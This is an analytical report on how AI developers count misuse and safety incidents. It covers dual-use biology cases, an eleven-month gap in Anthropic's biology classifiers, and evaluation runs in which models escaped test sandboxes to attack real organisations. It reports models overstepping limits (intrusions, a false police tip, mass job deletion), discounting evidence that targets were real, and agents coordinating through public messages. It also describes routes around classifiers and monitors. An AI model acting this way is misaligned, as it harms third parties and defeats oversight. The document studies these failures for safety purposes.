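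The harm in a confirmed case can be as uncertain as the number of cases. For one romance scam, OpenAI relied mainly on what the scammers had typed, which suggested that they were talking to hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify this. Operators may also exaggerate their impact. Those behind a Russian influence operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 asked ChatGPT to find events they could take credit for in reports to their superiors, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed*. OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts were involved.

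Google's reports in the autumn of 2026 show how quickly a null result can become outdated. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that in September Google's analysts had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous systems against real targets. In November they described a system that found and exploited software flaws without human intervention, and linked it to activity against French websites, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. Attackers may have started using such systems between the two reports, or Google may have missed earlier ones. Anthropic had already reported a largely autonomous spying campaign in November 2025, although people still chose its targets, so the companies may also define autonomous attacks differently.

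### Five biological cases

The biological cases in Anthropic's September report are a very small number of finds from a very large flow of conversations. All five involved working scientists and research with a plausible beneficial use:

| Research | Did the biology classifier stop it? | Beneficial use | Reason for concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity | It blocked the original requests | Vaccines and treatments | The work was to take place at a military institute |
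| Adapting bird flu to mammals | No, the researcher used Anthropic's weakest models | Early warning of a natural pandemic strain | The plan could create a virus with greater pandemic potential |
| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, disable immunity | No | Weakening the virus | The same knowledge could help to strengthen one |
| Designing molecules based on venom | Largely not | Painkillers and antidepressants | Some designs could cause paralysis |
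| Redesigning toxins | Largely not | Medical treatments | The researcher had Claude keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports |

Anthropic explains most fully how it found the first case. In May 2026 its classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The classifier had also blocked all the related exchanges, but staff investigated further because of the military connection. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform sent some traffic through a service that did not retain conversations, and the platform's developer built a way to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

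The third case also came from a reseller, which had more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer used the Opus 5 model to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The classifier allowed this because the proposal focused on weakening the virus. It also allowed most of the venom and toxin work, because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from making known biological weapons, and these researchers were working on new compounds.

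Anthropic judged the cases by their context, including the researcher's institution, funding and attempts at concealment. A scientist in an unsupported country has to disguise their location to use Claude for any purpose, even cancer research, so the disguise is little evidence of weapons work. Asking for deliberately vague descriptions of a toxin is more suspicious, although a scientist might also do that to protect unpublished work or follow a funder's secrecy rules.

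Anthropic argues that capable offenders will make their work look beneficial, and that some researchers may not know the purpose of their own work. It cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of scientists believed they were doing basic or defensive research. This is a good reason not to treat an innocent explanation as proof of innocence. But an innocent explanation is not evidence of a hidden programme either, just as the absence of sabotage during the war was not evidence of a Fifth Column.

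The company says it is not claiming that the scientists intended harm. It banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for evading its regional restrictions, so it did not have to decide what the research was for. The number of published finds is zero if a find means a person whom investigators have shown to be seeking a biological weapon, and at least five if it means research that could help someone make one.

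Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could also have had harmful uses. The company does not say how many belonged to each group or how many conversations it searched. Even with those numbers, the result would not show how common such research is among Claude's users, because Anthropic chose the activity by institution.

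Outsiders can't easily check these judgements, because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, the countries and some of the biological agents to protect the people involved. Anthropic mentions no independent review in its account of the five cases. In *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story published by WDBO, the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun called it uncomfortable that companies have to make such value judgements for society without democratic oversight. An expert panel with access to the conversations could judge the cases without making the scientists' names public.

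### When a company tells the authorities

Banning a dangerous person's account leaves their plans intact, so detecting them may be useful only if the company tells someone who can intervene. Anthropic publishes a count of its reports to NCMEC, but for the cases in its threat report it says only that it shared information with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". It also publishes data on governments' requests for user information, but that data doesn't show how often the company contacts the authorities on its own initiative.

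Suppose a company bans 2,000 accounts in a year for conversations about violence, and four of the users will later attack someone. It refers the 20 most alarming cases to the police, including one of the four. The monitoring found all four attackers, but three fell below the threshold for referral. If the company referred all 2,000 users, the police would have every attacker's name but would have to investigate 500 people for each attacker. The company would report 2,000 bans under either policy.

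When the aim is to prevent harm, the yield calculation must therefore also include the share of confirmed cases that the company refers to the police. A company could estimate how many serious cases its referral threshold misses by checking whether people later arrested for attacks had accounts that it had banned but not reported. It could also ask the police how many of its referrals proved useful. Neither the FBI nor the NSA did this kind of follow-up at the time for the phone-records programme.

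### Are there few serious cases, or few that companies can see?

Some evidence suggests that safeguards prevent serious misuse. The bird-flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude but used only weak models, which Anthropic judged had mostly provided clerical help. In its cyber investigations, Anthropic found no malicious activity on its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards, although Mythos also has far fewer users because it is not open to the public. In a more direct example of deterrence, employees of the Chinese company Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking abilities after its safeguards disrupted their attempts.

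But Zhipu's employees then switched to an older Claude model and a rival company's model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. The chikungunya platform also sent refused requests to other models. In the Chinese influence case, ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the user's later reports suggested that the operators had launched it without ChatGPT. A company that looked only at its own service could mistake each of these cases for successful prevention.

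Other evidence suggests that capable users can avoid detection. The weapons developers in Anthropic's report split their work across many sessions so that no single session revealed their purpose. A network of fake dating apps used Claude to send about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, and no single exchange revealed the fraud.

Companies may also find a disproportionate number of careless offenders. The Russian influence operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors. Darren Linvill, who studies such operations at Clemson University, told NPR that this shortcut helped get them caught (KJZZ, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026). Operators who wrote their own reports would have given OpenAI less to find.

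The published cases can't show how many careful users there are, but they show at least one gap in coverage. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform, the operator regained access within days. The platform's customers continued to reach Claude through partners that kept no record of their conversations, so investigators could not read what the customers had asked.

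## A search of 133 million AI exchanges for biological misuse

From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on its conversations with contractors who test and rate Anthropic's models. Anthropic disclosed this on 14 August 2026 in the second edition of its *Risk Report* (2026). By then it had searched the contractors' conversations, about 133 million exchanges, and found no clearly concerning misuse. But staff read only a small part of what the search flagged, and fewer than a tenth of the transcripts from the group in which an attacker would have been hardest to recognise.

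### Why nobody saw an alert

AI companies pay people to talk to their models and judge the answers, then train the models on those judgements. Anthropic relied on outside vendors to vet many of these contractors. The gap in safeguards began when the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model with the stricter protections described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a software setting meant only for internal use stopped the classifiers from blocking anything on the contractors' platforms and stopped the system from logging what the classifiers would have flagged. About 50,000 people had access, and the vast majority could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

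If blocking alone had failed, the log would have shown dangerous requests getting through, and a reviewer would probably have noticed. But logging was off too, so a contractor could have asked about weapons every day without triggering an alert. Coverage was zero, so the expected number of finds was also zero, no matter how much misuse there was.

The lack of alerts should still have looked odd. If the classifiers had wrongly flagged one innocent exchange in 10,000, the contractors' traffic would have produced about 13,300 false alerts in eleven months, or 40 a day. A chart of alerts by channel would have shown that a very busy channel had none. Sending a known harmful request through every channel daily would have been a more direct check and could have exposed the fault within a day.

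The cost of running the classifiers doesn't explain the gap. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put it at close to 5% of the cost of running some models, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.'s Direst Risks* (2026). Anthropic had decided to pay that, but the flag kept the classifiers from running for one group of users.

### How the February rating changed

Anthropic published its first *Risk Report* (2026) in February, while the gap was still open. It rated the risk that individuals or small groups with limited resources would use its models to obtain known kinds of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The defences it listed included real-time classifiers and manual vetting of users exempt from them. The contractors were exempt in practice, but Anthropic had not vetted them. It now says many of the vendors could not have screened out even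 the kind of person this rating covers.

In August, Anthropic acknowledged that the February assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface" and changed its rating for that month from very low to low. The current rating is "low but not negligible", according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*.

Anthropic was right to raise its risk rating from "very low" to "low" even though it had found no misuse, because a small gap in coverage can account for most of the risk when the other defences are good. Suppose the classifiers miss 1% of the dangerous requests they check, and 2% of all dangerous requests go through a channel they don't check. About 3% of dangerous requests then get past the classifiers, three times as many as Anthropic would have assumed. But Anthropic doesn't give probabilities for "very low" and "low", so outsiders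 can't tell whether it thinks the gap doubled the risk or multiplied it by ten.

Anthropic assesses new kinds of weapon separately, and its risk rating for them stayed at low, with substantial uncertainty, even though the standard behind the rating changed. The threshold used to be a model that could "significantly help" the people Anthropic worries about. Now a model must "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic says its models may significantly help such people but do not meet the new threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi considers replacing experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that.

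### From 133 million exchanges to 92 transcripts

Because the logs were empty, Anthropic had to go back to the conversations themselves. It had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message the contractors had sent and flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Who produced the transcript | Flagged as high risk | What staff did next |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same systems | 757 | Set them aside |
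| People taking part in red-teaming | 378 | Read 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | Read all of them |

*Red-teaming* is testing in which people play attackers, so many of its transcripts should look alarming. Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts they read, but they identified a handful of conversations with a possible dual use, meaning the same knowledge could serve good or harmful ends.

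The model flagged 1,197 transcripts from 133 million exchanges. A transcript can contain many exchanges, so the share of transcripts flagged depends on their average length. If the average transcript had five exchanges, there were about 27 million transcripts and the model flagged one in 22,000. If it had twenty, there were about 6.7 million and the model flagged one in 5,600. Neither rate is an estimate of misuse, since about 95% of the flagged transcripts came from staff or red-teamers.

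The search concentrated on what people typed, which makes sense when there is so much to read. But a message such as "now do the same for the next one" can be dangerous or harmless depending on the answer before it. The search also covered only transcripts that Anthropic had retained, as the security blog ai.rud.is notes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

### How much the search could have missed

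The search found 378 red-team transcripts, which shows that it can detect harmful biological content in this traffic. These transcripts amount to an unplanned seeded test, but the search's detection probability also depends on how many red-team transcripts it missed.

Suppose that five contractors outside the red-teaming exercises had seriously sought help with a weapon, each in one transcript, and that the search was as good at finding these as at finding the red-teamers' attempts. The chance that all five would have escaped depends on how many red-team transcripts really did seek such help:

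| Red-team transcripts seeking biological help | Share that the search flagged | Chance that all five real cases escape |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 95% | About 1 in 2 million |
| 1,000 | 38% | 9% |
| 4,000 | 9% | 61% |

The null result for contractors outside red-teaming would be very strong evidence if the top row is right, but almost worthless if the bottom row is. Anthropic can identify the red-team transcripts, so it could find out which row is closest to the truth. It would have to include only biology exercises, because a search for biological content shouldn't flag an attempt to extract a credit-card number. It would also need people to read some unflagged transcripts, since a red-teamer who gave up after one vague question may not have written anything harmful.

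Even this measurement might be too favourable, because red-teamers try to get a dangerous answer from the model and have no reason to hide from an investigator who reads the transcript a year later. A contractor with a real plan might have spread his questions over several tasks or made them look like homework.

The small number of flags on other contractors' conversations suggests that the threshold was strict. If there were 27 million transcripts, the search flagged only about one in 430,000 outside the company's own work and the red-teaming. Among 50,000 people, some must have asked innocent questions about viruses or toxins, and nearly all of those questions fell below the threshold. This kept the final review short but probably meant that the search missed more real cases. If the model also scored the transcripts it didn't flag, staff could read a few hundred that fell just short of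 high risk. Finding several worrying ones would show that the threshold was too high.

### The people whose job was to ask

Anthropic could have excluded real misuse when it set aside the red-team transcripts, because some red-teamers might not have been trustworthy. It acknowledges in a footnote that, before April 2026, a threat actor could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person could have asked Claude for help with a weapon as part of the job. Even if the search correctly flagged the conversation, the company might have set it aside as a test.

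Anthropic did sample this group, but the sample was too small to rule out much. By the rule of three, finding no cases in 30 transcripts puts the share of real cases below about 10%. Because the group had only 378 transcripts, the limit is slightly lower, at 9%, or about 34 transcripts. If one attacker had produced five of the 378, a random sample of 30 would have included none of them about two times in three.

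Those calculations assume that a reader would recognise a real attempt. A red-teamer and a real attacker may type the same words, so the reader also needs to know what the person had been told to do. A contractor who kept returning to one pathogen after being assigned something else would deserve a closer look, even if each transcript looked like an ordinary test.

A rough calculation shows how much the untested group matters. Suppose there was a 2% chance, before the search, that one attacker had used the channel and left one incriminating transcript. Suppose also that a red-teaming job is the best cover, so there is a 70% chance that the attacker had one. Let the search flag 80% of incriminating transcripts, and let readers recognise every real attempt outside red-teaming but only half of those within it. The chance of finding the attacker is then:

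0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 × (30 ÷ 378) × 0.5 ≈ 26%

The null result would lower the probability of an attacker only from 2% to about 1.5%. If staff had read all 378 transcripts, they would have had a 52% chance of finding the attacker, if there was one, and finding nothing would have lowered the probability to 1%. Reading the other 348 transcripts at 15 minutes each would take 87 hours, which is little work for a company that has already searched 133 million exchanges.

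Employees could also misuse the access behind the 757 transcripts from Anthropic's own teams. This is a milder problem because Anthropic chooses its own staff, while outside vendors chose the contractors.

### Can short conversations build a weapon?

Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, citing the null result and the fact that most of the conversations were short. According to ai.rud.is, the reasoning is that someone would need to keep coming back over weeks to get meaningful help with a biological weapon.

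One person can have many short conversations, which weakens this argument. Fifty thousand people produced the 133 million exchanges, an average of 2,660 each, or about eight a day for eleven months. Some contractors must have had far more. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards keeping customers' data for 30 days, partly to catch weapons projects spread over many requests. It could look for such projects among the contractors by grouping transcripts by person and checking whether anyone returned to the same dangerous subject over several weeks.

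thezvi agrees that sustained use is probably more dangerous but thinks that a single conversation could also help a great deal. Someone may have solved every problem but one, and a good answer to that one could let the whole project go ahead. Anthropic's argument therefore applies better to a novice who needs help throughout than to a trained biologist who is stuck on a single step.

A better reason for thinking the risk was low is that Claude is also trained to refuse such requests. Amodei calls the classifiers a second line of defence behind that training, so contractors did not automatically get the answers they asked for without the classifiers. However, people who rate models may work with versions whose training is unfinished, so refusals could have been less reliable on these platforms than in the public product.

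Few people want to build a biological weapon, and even fewer would take a job rating chatbots in order to build one. This is probably a stronger reason than the search to conclude that no serious harm occurred. The search adds some evidence, mostly about contractors who weren't red-teamers.

### Gaps that nobody has found yet

Because of the discovery, Anthropic also writes that there is now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us" in the rest of its safeguards. thezvi thinks this is the right worry, and adds that such mistakes often last a long time and affect a lot of traffic.

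How long a gap lasts matters as much as how often one appears. A company that creates one serious gap a year, with no overlap, will have a gap open about 92% of the time if it takes eleven months to notice each one, and about 8% of the time if it takes a month. The contractor gap is a single case, but it shows that a serious fault in these safeguards could go unnoticed for most of a year.

Two other incidents in the August report suggest that Anthropic's monitoring does not reliably find such gaps. In April 2026 the company learned from an outsider that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software use a model. The key gave them access for several weeks to models outside their assigned work. For about two of those weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, running without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained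 the problem within 90 minutes of the tip. According to thezvi, the company also reviewed the logs and judged the risk low.

In the other incident, an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent a task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which also ran without monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People found out because of the damage. Anthropic believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

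A tip or visible damage exposed these two gaps. A gap that causes no damage and that no outsider reports could last much longer, so the known gaps are probably not a representative sample. In February, Anthropic described assessing its classifiers through red-teaming and bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who find flaws. Such tests show how well a classifier works where it is running, so making them more rigorous wouldn't reveal places where it isn't. thezvi remarks that if someone claimed to have got past the classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had used a route where the classifiers weren't running.

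Some exemptions from the classifiers are deliberate, and Anthropic has to judge their risk without a record of misuse. It considered the case of an outsider hijacking an exempt agent by hiding instructions in a web page, and thinks it extremely unlikely that this would give meaningful help with a biological weapon. Anthropic argues that if hijacking worked reliably, people would already be using it to get free computing for ordinary tasks, and nobody seems to have done this on a large scale.

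The null result is good evidence against large schemes, because many people would like free computing and a large scheme would probably show up in somebody's bills. It is weaker evidence against small schemes, because someone with one question about a pathogen might need to hijack an agent only once, while someone stealing enough computing to run a business would have to do it constantly.

Changes to the classifiers will also affect what future searches find. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how Anthropic rewrote the rules for what its biology classifier should block on Claude Fable 5, a publicly available model, and then retrained the classifier. The new version triggers on far fewer harmless questions but should still generally catch harmful requests and dual-use research, so a fall in biology alerts after such a change would not show that misuse had fallen.

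### Who else could check

ai.rud.is writes that an eleven-month failure that also disabled its own logging is "not a minor incident", regardless of what the search found. thezvi considers the rating of low but not negligible reasonable for now, and credits Anthropic for publishing failures it could have kept quiet.

Anthropic produced both the rating and the search that supports it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is connected with the company, can ask for an outside review of these reports but has not done so. thezvi would ask for one next time at the latest. A reviewer with access to the transcripts could read the remaining red-team cases, count how many of the red-teamers' attempts the search caught, and group the conversations by contractor.

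Anthropic says it disclosed its failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps. The Next Web reports that no competitor has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The lack of such disclosures is very weak evidence that competitors' safeguards don't have these gaps, because a company that had never checked its contractors' traffic would have nothing to publish either.

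## A search of AI test transcripts for unauthorised access

Anthropic's contractor search was for people who might have misused a model. In July 2026, the company began checking whether its own models had broken into real computer systems during tests that should have had no internet connection. By September it knew of four such incidents. That is one in 23,500 test runs or one in 69 million transcripts, depending on which search's total is used. Neither rate shows how likely a model is to break in when it has the chance.

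### Tests with an open connection

Before releasing a model, AI companies measure how well it can hack. In a *capture-the-flag* exercise, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from another machine. To find out what a model can do, Anthropic runs these exercises without the safeguards that normally stop its models from helping with attacks, so safety depends on keeping the test isolated from outside systems.

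An outside firm, Irregular, built some of the test environments. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In a few runs, a model went beyond its simulated target and entered real organisations' systems.

Seven test runs are now known to have involved an intrusion, but nobody noticed at the time. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), before July the company generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the tests had finished. A random 1% sample would have had about a 7% chance of including at least one of the seven runs.

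Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July had neither detected the intrusions nor contacted the company. A lack of complaints from outsiders therefore did not show that Anthropic's models were staying inside their tests.

### Three searches and four incidents

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The disclosure led Anthropic to start the first search, a review of its own tests, on 23 July, and it identified three incidents the next day. The review covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. The three incidents involved six runs, because Claude had attacked the same organisation in four runs of one exercise.

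To work quickly, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to do the search. The agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across the set in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They scanned it and found a fourth incident, which had gone undiscovered for about seven months. It was a single run from January with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

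Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including evaluations unrelated to hacking, training environments, and the logs of helper agents that a model had started. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts, which would have taken human readers about 770,000 hours at five minutes each. The search found the same four incidents, which comprise seven runs, and nothing else of similar or worse severity.

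Anthropic found the fourth incident while getting records ready for an outside reviewer, and widened the search because of it. Some press accounts wrongly credit the wide scan with finding that incident. The scan found no additional serious incidents, but it was still worth doing, since finding none in 481 million transcripts is much more reassuring than not having looked.

### One in 23,500 or one in 69 million

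The two searches give very different rates:

| | July review | Wide scan |
|---|---|---|
| Items searched | 141,006 runs | About 481 million transcripts |
| Runs with an intrusion | 6 | 7 |
| Rate | 1 in 23,500 | 1 in 69 million |

The second rate is about 2,900 times lower than the first, although the models' behaviour was the same. The number of finds rose by a sixth, but the number of items searched grew about 3,400-fold, which accounts for the entire fall. An airport's rate of weapons found would fall in the same way if it reported weapons per resident of the country instead of per passenger.

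The rate depends on what is counted. Among the 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, it is one in 1.3 million. A rate per transcript also differs from a rate per run, because the logs of helper agents add transcripts without adding runs.

The most useful denominator would be the number of runs in which a model had both instructions to attack something and a working internet connection. Even the July figure is too broad, because it includes runs in which Claude could have obtained access but didn't. All seven intrusions came from exercises that one partner had built. The chance of an intrusion was probably close to zero in most of the 481 million transcripts and far higher in a small group, so an average over the whole collection doesn't describe the risk in either group.

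Searching more of Anthropic's transcripts could not have found the same problem at other companies. OpenAI said its models had reached the public internet through a misconfiguration when Irregular tested them, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026).

### Unread transcripts and misread ones

The July search missed the January run because the run's transcript was not among those searched. This was a failure of coverage, as when the biology classifiers were not applied to the contractors' traffic. A failure of recognition occurs when a monitor checks the relevant transcript but classifies it as harmless. Anthropic later tested several kinds of monitor on the incidents and found that one kind would have missed one incident.

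The wide scan largely dealt with coverage. The evidence on recognition comes from four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, which served as a small seeded test. The scan found all four, but a scan with a 47% chance of detecting each incident would also find all four about 5% of the time, so the result is compatible with anything from mediocre to perfect detection. Counting the seven runs separately would overstate the scan's performance, because four of them were nearly the same attack. The test was also easy, because the scan's designers knew what these incidents looked like.

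Comparing the searches with each other gives a more favourable estimate of how much they found. The July review found three incidents, and the wide scan found those three plus one more. Ecologists' overlap method would put the total at 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4, leaving none to find. But the same method greatly underestimated the number of planted snares in Cambodia. A harder test would be for someone outside the project to plant altered versions of the incidents among the transcripts.

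The null result also covers only cases of "similar or worse severity". In October Anthropic disclosed further cases, less serious than the four, found in the transcript reviews begun in July. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that models had tried to get into or interfere with US government sites at federal, state and local level. In one case Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, was instructed to perform example tasks on random web pages. It submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police, where the tip was flagged as spam.

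### How often models act when the conditions are right

The rate in the logs combines two quantities:

rate in logs = share of transcripts with the triggering conditions × rate of harmful action under those conditions

A low rate in the logs can mean that models behave well under the conditions, or that the conditions hardly ever occur. The logs alone aren't enough to tell which is true, so Anthropic built simulated exercises to measure how models behave under the conditions. In the exercise most similar to the incidents, the model could complete the task only by going outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5, a powerful model with restricted access, took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

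If the models in the real incidents did harm in about 80% of the runs that met the conditions, seven harmful runs would mean that only about nine of the 481 million runs had met them. At 30%, about 23 would have. This calculation is rough because the incidents involved several models, but it shows that one harmful run in 69 million is compatible with a model that usually does harm when the conditions are met.

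It also shows how quickly the number of incidents could change. Suppose a company replaces a model that has an 80% rate with one that has a 30% rate. If the conditions stay as rare as before, incidents fall by more than 60%. But if wider use of agents makes the conditions ten times as common, incidents almost quadruple despite the lower rate.

The rate under "the conditions" is itself several different rates:

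| Simulated scenario | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercise with no permitted solution | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Coding work that can't be finished without crossing the test's boundary | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Simplified version of the Hugging Face attack | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to conduct a cyberattack. The middle row is some evidence against relying on this, because its tasks were in software engineering, data work and similar fields, and the older model still tried to cross the boundary more often than not. As in the hacking exercise, the model couldn't complete these tasks legitimately, and Anthropic says it does not know how often conditions like that arise in deployment.

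The exact percentages are doubtful for two reasons. The automated auditor that ran the simulations was trying to bring out bad behaviour, so a fixed test would probably give lower rates. Also, in every run with severe harm, the model's written reasoning described some part of the situation as fake, and the situation was fake. A model might act more carefully where real people could get hurt.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, are less willing to discount such results. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran their own simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.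 That seems right, because models in the real incidents also described real systems as simulated.

### Ten runs out of 122

AISI's own incident provides a rate from the live internet. AISI had been running a hacking exercise with seven models, and had deliberately given them internet access and switched off their developers' safeguards against hacking. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. Staff stopped the tests within about an hour, then reviewed every run using automated scans and expert readers. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions by models against real people or organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

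Ten in 122 is about 8%, or one run in twelve. Every run had an internet connection, so this denominator is much closer to a count of opportunities than either of Anthropic's. But the 8% is an average over very different models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0% |

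If AISI had used Mythos 5 for all 122 runs, it might have seen about 25 runs with unsanctioned actions instead of ten. It would have seen just one such run if it had left out Mythos 5 and done only the other 79 runs.

The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. Treating the 43 runs of Mythos 5 as independent gives a plausible range of 11% to 35% for the true rate. The real uncertainty is greater because some runs influenced others.

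In a number of runs, the exercise was also faulty because the prompt wrongly implied that the task couldn't be solved within the permitted scope. This may have pushed the models towards forbidden solutions, but it can't be the whole explanation, since AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs where the model had the instructions it needed. AISI can't yet say how likely the behaviour is in other contexts.

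The rate is even higher when the count starts later in a run. Anthropic replayed the transcript of AISI's most serious case from a particular point, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The replays started from a run known to have led to an attack, whereas the 21% includes runs that never got near one, so the two rates are compatible. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), an explicit warning about harm to real people, inserted before the attack began, cut the 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped of its own accord in only 2% of replays.

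### A revised explanation

In July Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make models act as their developers intend. The company reasoned that the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise because they had been told they were offline. It was also encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

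Anthropic withdrew much of this in its September assessment. It now thinks that the models were reckless in pursuing their task and that their reasoning was biased towards reading the evidence as simulated. In one test, it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in its written reasoning only about 1% of the time. Anthropic says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written.

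The run in which the model backed away was also weak evidence. Anthropic had taken it as a hopeful sign about newer models, but when the company replayed the run from that moment, the model backed away again in only about 5% of replays.

The two changes together altered what the finds were evidence of, though neither altered the number of finds. Closing the open connection solves the problem if that connection was the only cause. But if the way a model handles an impossible task also contributed, the problem can recur in places where the connection is supposed to be open.

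### What METR has published since

By 9 September Anthropic had signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. The agreement gave METR access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Its initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR does not appear to have published any findings by early November.

METR's other publications from these months address different questions. At the end of August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a fuller account. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from that report and did not examine the incident transcripts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic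 in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI speeds up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this assessment is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

In that November assessment, METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the incident review works the same way, readers will have to take part of it on trust. For now, the count of four comes from Anthropic's own searches. An investigator with full access could check whether those searches left out any other set of transcripts, and plant test cases to measure how many intrusions the wide scan would have detected.
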